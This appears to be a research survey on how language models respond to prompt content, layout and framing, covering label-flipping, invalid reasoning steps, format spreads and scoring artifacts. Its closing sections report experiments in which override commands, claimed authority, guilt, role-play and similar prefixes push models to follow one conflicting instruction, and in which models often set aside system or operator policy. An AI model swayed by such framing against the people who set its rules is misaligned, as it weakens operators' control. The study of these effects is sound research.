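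Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, was better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" from the examples, but it was less likely to adopt reversed labels. With reversed labels in the examples, PaLM's accuracy against the correct labels fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. The training had apparently made the usual meanings of the label words harder to override.

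Later small models respond to reversed labels, but they don't adopt the reversed rule. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen et al., 2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, released in 2024, averaged 69.5% across eight tasks with no examples, 79.3% with eight correct examples and 52.8% with eight reversed ones. On film reviews, it scored 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with reversed ones. The latter is close to chance, so the model followed neither rule consistently.

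The "semantic override rate" that Krishna Kumar reports for small models had to be zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, and no answer can match both. It therefore doesn't support Krishna Kumar's conclusion that small models cannot override the meanings of labels. The accuracies are better evidence, and they imply a content effect of 45 points on film reviews.

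### Recognising a task and learning one

Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from a prompt or recognised old ones. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found a way to measure the two separately. In task recognition, a model identifies a familiar task from the texts and labels and then applies what it learned in training. In task learning, it works out a new rule from the way texts and labels go together. If only recognition is at work, the pairing makes no difference:

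p(y | x, pairs (x₁, y₁) … (xₖ, yₖ)) = p(y | x, texts x₁ … xₖ, labels y₁ … yₖ)

The right-hand side contains the same texts and labels, but no information about which belongs to which.

Pan and colleagues used random labels to measure recognition. To measure learning, they removed all description of the task and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols. They reassigned these new labels for every prompt, because even "0" has a slightly negative association. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets.

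With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and as prompts included more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models did poorly regardless of the number of examples, but large ones improved steadily as examples were added. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well with arbitrary numbers as labels as they did with correct, meaningful labels.

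The distinction between recognizing a task and learning it from the examples explains most of the disagreement. Random labels prevent learning but leave recognition intact, so they barely reduce performance when a model depends on recognition. Most of the models that Min and colleagues tested had at most 13 billion parameters and probably depended on recognition. Larger models can learn from correct pairs and lose that advantage when the labels are random. Reversed labels bring the two abilities into conflict, and the outcome depends on which is stronger.

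Model size explains only part of the results. GPT-J, a small model, still lost up to 80 points on hate speech. The largest GPT-3 learned to use arbitrary numbers as labels but did not learn to reverse familiar labels, so overriding an old meaning is evidently harder than learning a new one. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might handle abstract labels by linking them to concepts it already has, which would be a more advanced kind of recognition.

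Min and colleagues expected their finding to extend to written instructions, which would mean that instructions mainly call up abilities a model already has. That is plausible for a familiar task, but not for a requirement the model cannot guess. In that case, a few words of content can make a very large difference, but only to a model able to act on them. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, asked 36 models to write a sentence containing four given words, which have 24 possible orders, with or without the phrase "in the specified order". With the phrase, the share of Llama 3.1 405B's sentences that used all four words in the right order rose from 19% to 74%. The phrase did nothing for Llama 3.2 1B, and little or nothing for some much larger models, such as Qwen2-72B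 and Mistral Large.

### Worked reasoning with invalid steps

Examples can also include the working that leads to an answer. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, encourages the model to write out its own steps. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested whether the steps in the examples had to make sense. In one example, Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42 and they ate 35, and the question is how many were left. The researchers rewrote the working in all the examples and gave them to text-davinci-002 with 800 grade-school arithmetic problems.

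| Working in the examples | The chocolate example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 15.4% |
| Valid | 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39 | 48.5% |
| Invalid | 42 − 32 = 10, then 10 + 35 = 45, then 45 − 6 = 39 | 39.5% |
| Out of order | They eat 74, have 32 left, and only then does Leah start with 39 | 23.1% |
| Irrelevant | Patricia's hair: 19 + 31 = 50, then 50 − 29 = 21 | 11.0% |

When the model was shown invalid steps and still answered correctly, it usually used valid steps to get there. Wang, Min and colleagues say the invalid examples retained 80–90% of the performance, but this figure includes the 15.4% that the model scored without any working. Above that baseline, the invalid steps kept 73% of the gain. The researchers also counted 196 problems that the model solved with only one of the two prompts, 134 with valid reasoning and 62 with invalid reasoning. So uneven a split would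 almost never occur by chance, so validity did matter, though less than most people would expect.

The steps had to stay relevant to the question and in a sensible order. Examples with irrelevant working did worse than examples with no working, and 15 of the 20 answers that the researchers inspected were also off topic. The irrelevant examples also ended in wrong answers, such as 21 chocolates, so they had two faults. When only the story was irrelevant and the numbers were right, accuracy was 32.8%. None of the changes had a significant effect on Flan-PaLM, which had already trained on worked solutions to these kinds of task, so a model that knows how to solve a problem needs examples mostly as a cue to show its working.

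Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, extended the test to 23 harder tasks, using one model, OpenAI's Codex, and three examples per task. On average, examples with valid reasoning worked best, those with invalid reasoning did nearly as well, and both beat examples that gave only answers. Much of the content in the invalid examples was still correct. One about logical expressions stated the right order of operations and then added that English forbids multiple negatives. While preparing the prompts, the researchers found that published examples for at least three tasks already contained mistakes, including the claim that −61 × −3 = 123.

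A related experiment changed a model's training data instead of its prompt. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found that deleting, inserting or shuffling reasoning steps did far more damage than changing details within them. The structure disrupted here is the logical order of an argument, which is part of its content, although according to the paper's subtitle structure matters and content does not.

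### Reasoning models and other recent systems

Reasoning models are trained to write out long working before they answer, usually through rewards for correct final answers. No published study seems to have repeated the random-label or invalid-step tests on them. The closest is *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters that follow instructions but lack this training. Accuracy mostly changed little when the researchers shuffled all the words in worked maths examples, or replaced half or all of the words with "XXX".

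This resembles the 2022 result, except that the correct examples didn't help either. In most settings, the models did at least as well with only an instruction to reason step by step and put the answer in a box. The examples had about zero total effect, so there was no gain to attribute to their mere presence. Older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still benefited from examples.

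Examples had seemed to help the stronger models because of a scoring fault. A widely used program took the last number in a response as the answer, so it missed correct answers inside a box. Under this program, even an example reduced to "xxx" and the phrase "So the answer is" raised scores, while one consisting entirely of "xxx" did not. The examples containing the phrase primed the models by changing how they wrote down their answers.

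Nearly equal scores can also hide large changes in behaviour. On 1,319 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.1 8B's error count differed by only one between a prompt with eight examples and a prompt with none. Yet adding the examples changed whether the answer was correct on 183 problems, and only 91 problems were wrong under both prompts.

Good examples can make reasoning models less accurate. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-distilled models full solutions to problems closely matching each question. Adding one solution lowered accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by roughly 6 to 16 points, and adding three lowered it by up to 35. The models often copied steps that didn't apply. In one case, the example and the question both used the digits 1 to 8, and the model reused the example's way of splitting them, which made no sense for the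 new problem. Examples can thus mislead a reasoning model through their content, so the model isn't responding only to their form.

In contrast, *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one worked example gave R1-distilled models of 1.5, 14 and 32 billion parameters their best scores on the 2024 competition, though further examples often lowered scores. The largest model's reported gain was 467%, so it must have solved fewer than 18% of the problems without an example. Because that score is so low, the example may have fixed a fault in the basic prompt rather than improved the reasoning. *From Harm to Help* also chose examples similar to the question, which makes copying more likely.

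We don't yet know how a reasoning model would treat reversed labels. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 readily favors information in the prompt over its own knowledge when the two conflict, so it might well follow reversed labels. But that finding concerns information stated in the prompt, and a model would have to infer the reversed rule from the labels.

In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested a subtler change, editing example sentences while keeping the labels correct. For instance, they changed "I can say" that a film is wonderful to "I can't say", and changed the label from positive to negative to match. They tested several generations of models, up to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, with 32 examples per prompt. Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell as the share of edited examples rose, sometimes below the score with no examples. The drop was larger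 for smaller models. The task, the possible labels and the layout stayed the same throughout, so the difference came from what the example sentences said.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, built prompts in which copying a nearby example gives one answer and following the rule behind the examples gives another. Of 17 models, about a third tended towards the copied answer, a few showed no clear tendency, and the rest tended towards the answer that fitted the rule. The models in this last group were also generally more accurate.

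## Changing the layout while keeping the meaning

Unlike Min and colleagues, who kept the arrangement of a prompt and changed what its examples taught, studies of layout keep the words and change only the format. The best-known result comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which found two layouts of the same prompt with accuracies 76 percentage points apart. That figure may overstate how much format usually matters, because the researchers were searching for the best and worst layouts, on models that newer ones have long since replaced.

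### A grammar of layouts

Any comparison of layouts needs a rule for deciding when two prompts differ only in layout. Sclar and colleagues wrote theirs as a grammar, a small set of rules that generates every permitted format. The basic unit is a field, such as `Passage: <text>`, where `<text>` marks the place for the passage itself:

field = f(d) + s + text

Here d is the descriptor ("Passage"), s is the separator (a colon and a space), and f sets the capitals. A further rule joins fields with a spacing string c, such as a line break or a comma:

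format = field₁ + c + field₂ + c + … + fieldₙ

Another rule builds numbered lists, such as answer options. The numbers can be digits, letters or Roman numerals, and the list can show them as (A), [A] or <A>. The researchers filled all these slots with values that people typically use in prompts.

Two formats count as equivalent if they apply the same rules to the same descriptors in the same order. "Passage" may become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". Extra restrictions exclude unnatural layouts, such as a line break inside a field when the fields themselves share a line. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match, so that it still refers to the listed options. The rest of the instruction, the worked examples and their order stay the same.

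One of the tasks gives the model a short passage and asks whether the stereotype or reversed stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. The table shows two equivalent layouts of one question. The passage is invented, but the layouts and accuracies come from the experiments with LLaMA-2-7B.

| | With colons | With spaces |
|---|---|---|
| First line | `passage:The plumber was rude` | `passage The plumber was rude` |
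| Second line | ` answer:` | ` answer` |
| Accuracy when software ranks the four labels | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy when the model writes its answer | 61.2% | 33.2% |

For the first accuracy, the software computes the probability the model gives each of the four labels and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. For the second, the model writes freely, and the software checks whether the text begins with the right label. Random guessing among four labels would be right about 25% of the time, so confusion alone can't explain a score of 4.3%. The colons apparently pushed the model towards a label that was usually wrong. But the model did better with this same layout when it wrote its own answers, which suggests that the colons hadn't stopped it from understanding the task.

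### Searching for the best and worst

Sclar and colleagues define the spread of a model on a task as the distance between its extremes:

spread = highest accuracy of any format − lowest accuracy of any format

Answering 1,000 questions in each of 320 formats would take 320,000 runs. Their program, FormatSpread, saves most of these by treating the search like a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is a machine, and a correct answer is a payout. For format i, the program counts the questions tried, Nᵢ, and the correct answers, Sᵢ. In each round it draws a random number for every format:

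θᵢ ~ Beta(αᵢ + Sᵢ, βᵢ + Nᵢ − Sᵢ)

This distribution covers the plausible accuracies for the format, and it narrows as results accumulate. The constants α and β set the starting guess. The program tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions (20 in the researchers' trials), then updates the counts and draws again. Halfway through its allotted runs, it switches to testing the format with the lowest draw, to look for the worst format. This method is called Thompson sampling. With 51,200 runs, it came within one point of the true spread, compared with four points when the runs were divided evenly among the formats.

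The researchers tested LLaMA-2 at three sizes, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, but several tasks had spreads above 70. When they searched 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, but the largest spreads were 87.6 and 56.2.

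The reported spreads therefore depend on how many formats the researchers tested, since testing more can widen a spread but never narrow it. They estimate that going from 10 to 20 formats would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of tasks. A single small edit usually changes accuracy much less. When the software ranked the labels, 11% of such edits changed accuracy by 5 points or more, and when the model wrote its answers, 24% did.

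It was also hard to predict which format would do well. If one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, barely better than chance. Over a series of small format changes, accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily any more often than chance would produce. This fits poorly with context priming, because if looking like an instruction helped, some of these layouts should have helped most models, but they didn't.

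Layout can also change which of two models scores higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points under one format, the other model won by at least two points under another format 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report a range of scores across formats. These results don't measure the effect of content, because every prompt contained the right instruction and correctly labelled examples.

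### How much comes from the scoring

The measured effect of layout can also depend on the scoring method, as in the colon example, where changing the method reversed the ranking of the two layouts. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies comes from scoring that misses correct answers. A model might answer a question with a letter, the words of the option, or a full sentence. A program that accepts only one of these will report a drop in accuracy whenever a new prompt changes the form of the model's answers. Comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" can also mislead if the model was about to write a sentence.

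They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 12 versions of each prompt written by GPT-4o. On grade-school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when the software compared the probabilities of the options. The standard deviation was half a point when Gemini 2.0 Flash read the answers and judged whether they matched the correct one. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical ranking.

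Human annotators marked 600 answers from each dataset and largely agreed with the judge, so the judge's leniency is unlikely to explain the stability. On mathematics problems, conventional scoring was as stable as the judge because the scoring program accepted different ways of writing the same expression. The objection therefore applies to crude scoring of any kind.

The 12 versions change the wording as well as the numbering of options, so they don't test layout alone, but this makes the stable averages more impressive. However, Hua and colleagues did not search for the worst prompt, as Sclar and colleagues did, and an average can stay stable while many individual answers change. Human annotators judged Gemma 2 to be right in all 12 versions or wrong in all 12 on 86% of the school science questions, but on only 52% of a set of very difficult science questions. On nearly half of the difficult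 questions, then, the model was right in some versions and wrong in others, and faulty scoring can't explain that.

Studies also disagree about which scoring method is more sensitive to layout. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) found that ranking the options was more stable on all eight open models they tested. Gemma 2 9B's scores had a standard deviation of about 16 points across layouts when it wrote its answers and about 1.5 when the software ranked the options. Hua and colleagues report nearly the opposite for the same model. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, and Seleznyov and colleagues included two worked examples in each prompt, which may have made the model's preferences among the options more reliable. Measured sensitivity therefore depends on the combination of model, prompts and scoring method.

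### Right answers in the wrong form

When a program has to read a model's output, a correct label inside broken code is a real failure, because the program can't use it. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, measured wrong labels and broken formatting separately. They asked eight open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and to reply in JSON, a format that programs can read. Each reply had to contain the category, a supporting quotation and three short phrases from the item. They wrote one prompt and three paraphrases of it with the same requirements, and ran each of the four versions three times.

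For most models, paraphrasing rarely changed the category they gave. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B showed the sharpest contrast between category and format. They often gave the same category for more than 90% of the items, but their rate of valid JSON fell sharply under some paraphrases. The table shows the share of replies from which software could extract valid JSON.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
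|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% |

No paraphrase was bad for every model. Paraphrase 2 ruined Llama's output but worked well for Qwen, and Mistral's output hardly changed with any of them. Meeting every requirement was even harder. Qwen did so in 50.3% of its replies to the original prompt and 0.7% of those to the first paraphrase. Unlike the other models, Olmo 3 7B also had unstable categories.

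Maiti and Chowdhury varied the wording and the order of sections in their prompts, so their study is better evidence about paraphrase than about layout in the strict sense. They also cut every reply off after 150 tokens. A paraphrase that merely encouraged a long introduction could have left the JSON unfinished, which would be a less serious fault than not attempting it. The study still qualifies the scoring objection. A human or model judge could have recovered the right category from many of these replies, so the score would have looked stable even though a program that depended on the JSON would have failed.

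### Making models less sensitive

Seleznyov and colleagues compared several remedies on models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used 52 tasks and built their layouts from the same kinds of component as FormatSpread. The most successful remedy, batch calibration, assumes that a layout can push a model towards the same label on every question. It estimates this push from a batch of questions and subtracts it from the score of each label y:

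adjusted score(y) = log p(y | question) − average of log p(y) over the batch

Batch calibration raised accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread on six. It doesn't alter the model or help it understand the question, so its success suggests that much of the layout effect in these tasks is a constant bias towards certain labels. The 4.3% score in the colon example looks like an extreme case of this bias. The method works badly when one label is far more common than the rest, and its performance dropped more than that of the other remedies when the researchers made 90% of the answers the same.

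Another remedy averages the model's probabilities over several layouts. This reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad layout could spoil the average. Training on examples in many layouts raised accuracy considerably, but the spread fell significantly on only one model and increased on another.

Larger models needed less help. Budget limits allowed the researchers to test GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on only ten of the tasks:

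| Model | Accuracy | Average spread | Average spread after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

The last column shows results when the model answers each question in several layouts and the most common answer is used. This takes more computation but needs no access to the model's probabilities, and the other layouts can easily outvote a single bad one. Without voting, even these two models had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Both models date from early 2025, and Seleznyov and colleagues tested only classification and multiple-choice questions, so the figures don't show how a current coding agent would respond to a different layout of its rules.

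More recent work on training still uses small models. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained Llama and Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. Each dataset had several human-written templates that differed in wording and structure. Training on many templates generally beat training on one. For Llama 3.2 1B, the best schedule raised the score with the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363, on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answer. With every method they tried, though, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of the average score. Two methods that penalise a model for treating equivalent prompts differently rarely improved on simply mixing the templates.

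A gap between averages can also understate how much individual answers change. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis from the same project, measures what the averages hide:

interaction share = 1 − (gap between template averages) / (average gap on a single question)

If two templates each get half the questions right, but opposite halves, the gap between their averages is zero even though one succeeds and the other fails on every question. The interaction share is then 100%. The share would be zero if the same template were best on every question and another were always worst. Sadrieh found an average of 54% across models and datasets, and for Qwen3 the share fell from 66% at 0.6 billion parameters to 41% at 8 billion. The measure gives heavy weight to rare changes, since one odd answer among 15 templates can give a question the largest possible gap. But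 it explains why searching for the best template has limited value, because the best one often depends on the question.

Sadrieh also looked at why ordinary training leaves the problem in place. Each template of a question produces its own adjustment to the model's weights. In Llama 3.2 1B, for 57% of the weights, at least two templates produced adjustments in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the adjustments' size. Sadrieh's remedy discards the smallest fifth of the adjustments, chooses the direction with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. This roughly halved the variation between templates on the same question in the two smallest models, but it lost its advantage on the 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only small added components. Greater consistency didn't always mean greater accuracy, and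 on one question the trained model gave the same wrong answer for every template.

Sadrieh views scoring differently from Hua and colleagues. The gaps between templates shrink when the software only ranks a fixed set of options, and Sadrieh takes this as a sign that ranking hides real sensitivity. In ordinary use, people don't give the model a list of possible answers, so the form of its answer is part of its performance. How much that form matters depends on who reads the output.

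### Markdown, JSON, YAML and plain text

Developers more often choose between whole notations than between a colon and a space. The same two rules might look like this:

| Notation | The rules |
|---|---|
| Plain text | `Tone: formal. Maximum words: 200.` |
| Markdown | `- **Tone:** formal` and `- **Maximum words:** 200` |
| YAML | `tone: formal` and `max_words: 200` |
| JSON | `{"tone": "formal", "max_words": 200}` |

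*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports that He and colleagues compared these four notations in 2024 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete, and found that none was best everywhere. More capable models were less sensitive to the choice but still affected by it. In one case, GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about international law was 42% higher with JSON than with Markdown.

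Eliav's own experiments, from July 2026, tested newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. They also varied prompt length, since a layout that makes no difference in a short prompt might matter in a long one. The formats were Markdown, plain text, prose and a Markdown table. Rewriting a prompt as prose changes more than layout as defined here, because it requires new sentences, but the facts and rules stayed the same.

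For one experiment, Eliav generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training. The models received between roughly 2,000 and 512,000 tokens of the encyclopedia and answered questions such as the name of a system's star. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered almost perfectly in every format. Accuracy began to differ between formats as the text approached the limit of what a model could handle. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku answered 38% of questions correctly with plain text and 82–87% with the other formats. At 512,000, Claude Sonnet answered 87% correctly with plain text, 82% with tables and 67% with Markdown or prose.

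Eliav had planned to test whether any structure helps, or whether tables help in particular, and the results supported neither idea. Plain text was the worst format in one case and the best in another. These percentages come from 20 questions asked three times each, so a single difficult question can move a score by 5 points. Markdown also took about 26% more tokens than plain text for the same facts, and a table about 37% more, so at the top level Claude Sonnet had to read about 374,000 tokens in plain text and 471,000 in Markdown. Part of the advantage of plain text may be that it is shorter, though this can't explain why it was so bad for Claude Haiku. In three-quarters of its wrong answers with Markdown at that length, Claude Sonnet said it had insufficient information, so the format affected its willingness to answer as well as its ability to find the fact.

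The other experiment more closely resembles writing a system prompt. Each model wrote a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, such as an exact first word, an exact closing sentence and words to include or avoid. The rules appeared in one of the four formats, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The table shows how often an essay followed all the rules, averaged over the formats and positions.

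| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Eliav emphasises that the share of essays that follow every rule falls to about zero by 80 rules, whatever the format. Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to follow every rule at once. A model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 10 in 60% of essays and all 80 in fewer than 2%. Once every format scores zero, this measure can't be used to compare them. The share of individual rules followed is more informative, and on that measure Markdown and plain text were never more than about 5 percentage points apart. The difference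 was clearest for Qwen 35B, which did slightly better with plain text at five of the six rule counts.

Gemini was a large exception for the other two formats, prose and tables. With 80 rules, the share it followed was 11 points lower in prose and 15 points lower in a table than in plain text. Many of the failed replies contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private check of the rules. The position of the rules mattered about as much as their format, and the direction of the effect again depended on the model. With 160 rules, putting them in the user's message raised the share Claude Haiku followed by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7.

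Eliav did not include a placebo, such as a block of irrelevant rules in the same layout, so the experiment can't directly measure the effect of content. But a placebo would have produced almost no perfect essays, because no model would end its essay with the exact sentence a rule requires without reading that rule. With 10 rules, Claude Sonnet wrote a perfect essay 94% of the time. Nearly all of that compliance must come from what the rules say, and switching between Markdown and plain text changes the score by a few points at most.

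## Changing tone, authority and labels while keeping the task

The words "this is urgent" give a reader a reason to act differently, which a bullet point does not. Experiments on framing add or change such cues while keeping the task fixed. These cues can strongly affect which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, but they usually have little effect on how many factual questions it answers correctly.

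### Making two instructions compete

Current models carry out most simple, harmless requests whatever the tone, so adding "this is urgent" to a single request can have little effect. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, therefore give a model two conflicting requests. They split each request into a directive, which specifies the task, and an influence prefix, a short phrase before the directive that leaves the task unchanged. They wrote 50 pairs of conflicting directives and 400 prefixes averaging eight words.

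In one pair, a directive asks for a paragraph arguing that remote work improves a team's productivity, and the other asks for a paragraph arguing that it reduces it. Both forbid any mention of opposing views. The measurement has four steps:

1. The model receives both directives in one message without a prefix. It usually writes something for each.
2. The researchers put a prefix before the second directive, such as "I've been patient and understanding with you. Please help me now with:".
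3. Another model, gpt-oss-20B, judges whether the answer follows only the directive with the prefix, only the other one, both or neither. It agreed with the researchers on all 200 answers that they checked.
4. The researchers swap the directives and repeat the test, so that the prefix now supports the opposite argument.

The researchers tested each prefix on 50 pairs in both orders, which gave 100 answers per prefix from each model. Qwen3-235B followed only the second directive in 2% of answers without a prefix and in 78% with a prefix that, like this one, appealed to a favour owed. As a placebo, the researchers also inserted nonsense Latin of similar length in the same position. The table shows how often each model followed only the second directive.

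| Model | No prefix | Nonsense text | Meaningful prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 2.0% | 12.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.0% | 42.1% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.0% | 42.1% | 60.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.0% | 21.3% | 44.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.0% | 14.2% | 26.6% |

On average, adding a nonsense prefix added 22.5 points, and making the prefix meaningful added another 20.6. But nonsense also raised the share of answers that followed only the *other* directive, from 9% to 30%, so its main effect was to stop models from attempting both tasks. The Qwen models leaned towards the directive after the nonsense, and sometimes copied the nonsense into their answers as a heading, while Mistral 7B leaned strongly towards the other directive. Meaningful prefixes shifted all five models towards the directive they accompanied.

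The researchers sorted the prefixes into 13 strategies in four clusters. The percentages below are averages over the five models.

| Cluster | Strategies, and how often models followed only the framed directive |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Claimed status 62%; override commands 57%; endorsement by an authority 45% |
| Social contract | Reciprocity 63%; rapport 52%; commitment and consistency 39%; social proof 26% |
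| Emotional | Distress and urgency 52%; guilt 42%; appeals to virtue 38% |
| Narrative | Fictional role-play 47%; legitimising context 40%; hypotheticals 25% |

The models largely agreed on this ranking (concordance 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings). The two weakest strategies did no better than nonsense, which averaged 26%. The ten strongest individual prefixes succeeded 74–85% of the time, and the ten weakest less than 11%.

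The researchers measured these percentages in a setup that makes the effects of framing easy to detect. In a preliminary test, the results varied about nine times as much when the prefix came before the second directive as when it came before the first, so they always put it before the second. They also used short, generic phrases and no system prompt. A longer explanation that fitted the task might have a different effect, especially for the narrative strategies, which depend on context.

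### Authority, expertise and consensus against the system role

Developers also rely on the distinction between the system prompt and the user's messages to settle conflicts. OpenAI's 2024 specification stated that the developer's message should take precedence. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this ranking with more familiar social ones. It combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible requirements, such as responding in English or in French, or writing at least 300 words or fewer than 50. The six models tested are now out of date: Qwen 7B, Llama 8B and 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Given only one of the requirements, the models met it 75–91% of the time. When the system prompt contained one requirement and the user's message the other, the models met the system prompt's requirement between 10% and 46% of the time on average, depending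 on the model.

The researchers then put both requirements in one user message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of experts. They measured how often a model sided with the higher rank when it met exactly one requirement:

priority ratio = higher-ranked only / (higher-ranked only + lower-ranked only)

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
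|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social rank influences models more than the system and user roles do, and every social score in the table is higher than the system score beside it. However, each requirement had the higher rank in half of the trials, so a model that ignored rank would score about 50%. Claude sided with the intern more often than with the CEO, and Qwen barely distinguished between them. Only consensus clearly led all three models to favour the higher-ranked requirement.

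Consensus did best in this experiment, but social proof, which also appeals to what most others do, was near the bottom of the other study's prefix ranking. The consensus claim was that most experts recommend a requirement, which is a reason to prefer it to the alternative. The sample prefix for social proof was that most AI assistants have managed the task, which is hardly a reason to choose that task over another. The difference in results is unsurprising if models respond to what these sentences mean.

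The comparison between social and system rank also changed several things at once. The system prompt's requirement came first, in a separate message, while the user's requirement was in the same message as the task. The social requirements were together in one message. A low score for the system prompt could therefore reflect its position as much as its role.

### Order, role and label

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) varied these factors separately. Its 1,080 scenarios contain up to five instructions that no answer can satisfy together, such as five ways of capitalising the names of data fields. The instructions come from five "seats": the operator's policy, a project's configuration, the user, the result of a tool and a saved note. The researchers kept the wording of the instructions the same and changed how they reached the model. They tested 14 open models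 from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families, with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. They ran the Qwen models with and without written reasoning, which made 26 combinations of model and setting. The percentages below exclude replies that followed none of the competing instructions.

When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the earlier one 72–95% of the time, compared with 23–63% when the instructions were in separate messages. When an operator's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later instructions, Qwen 3 followed the policy only 6–17% of the time and Qwen 3.5 did so 12–42% of the time. The smaller gpt-oss model followed it 63% of the time and the larger one 76%. The larger model's figure drops to 51% if replies in which it took no action count as failures. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above user messages, which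 may explain the difference from Qwen, though the model families also differ in other ways.

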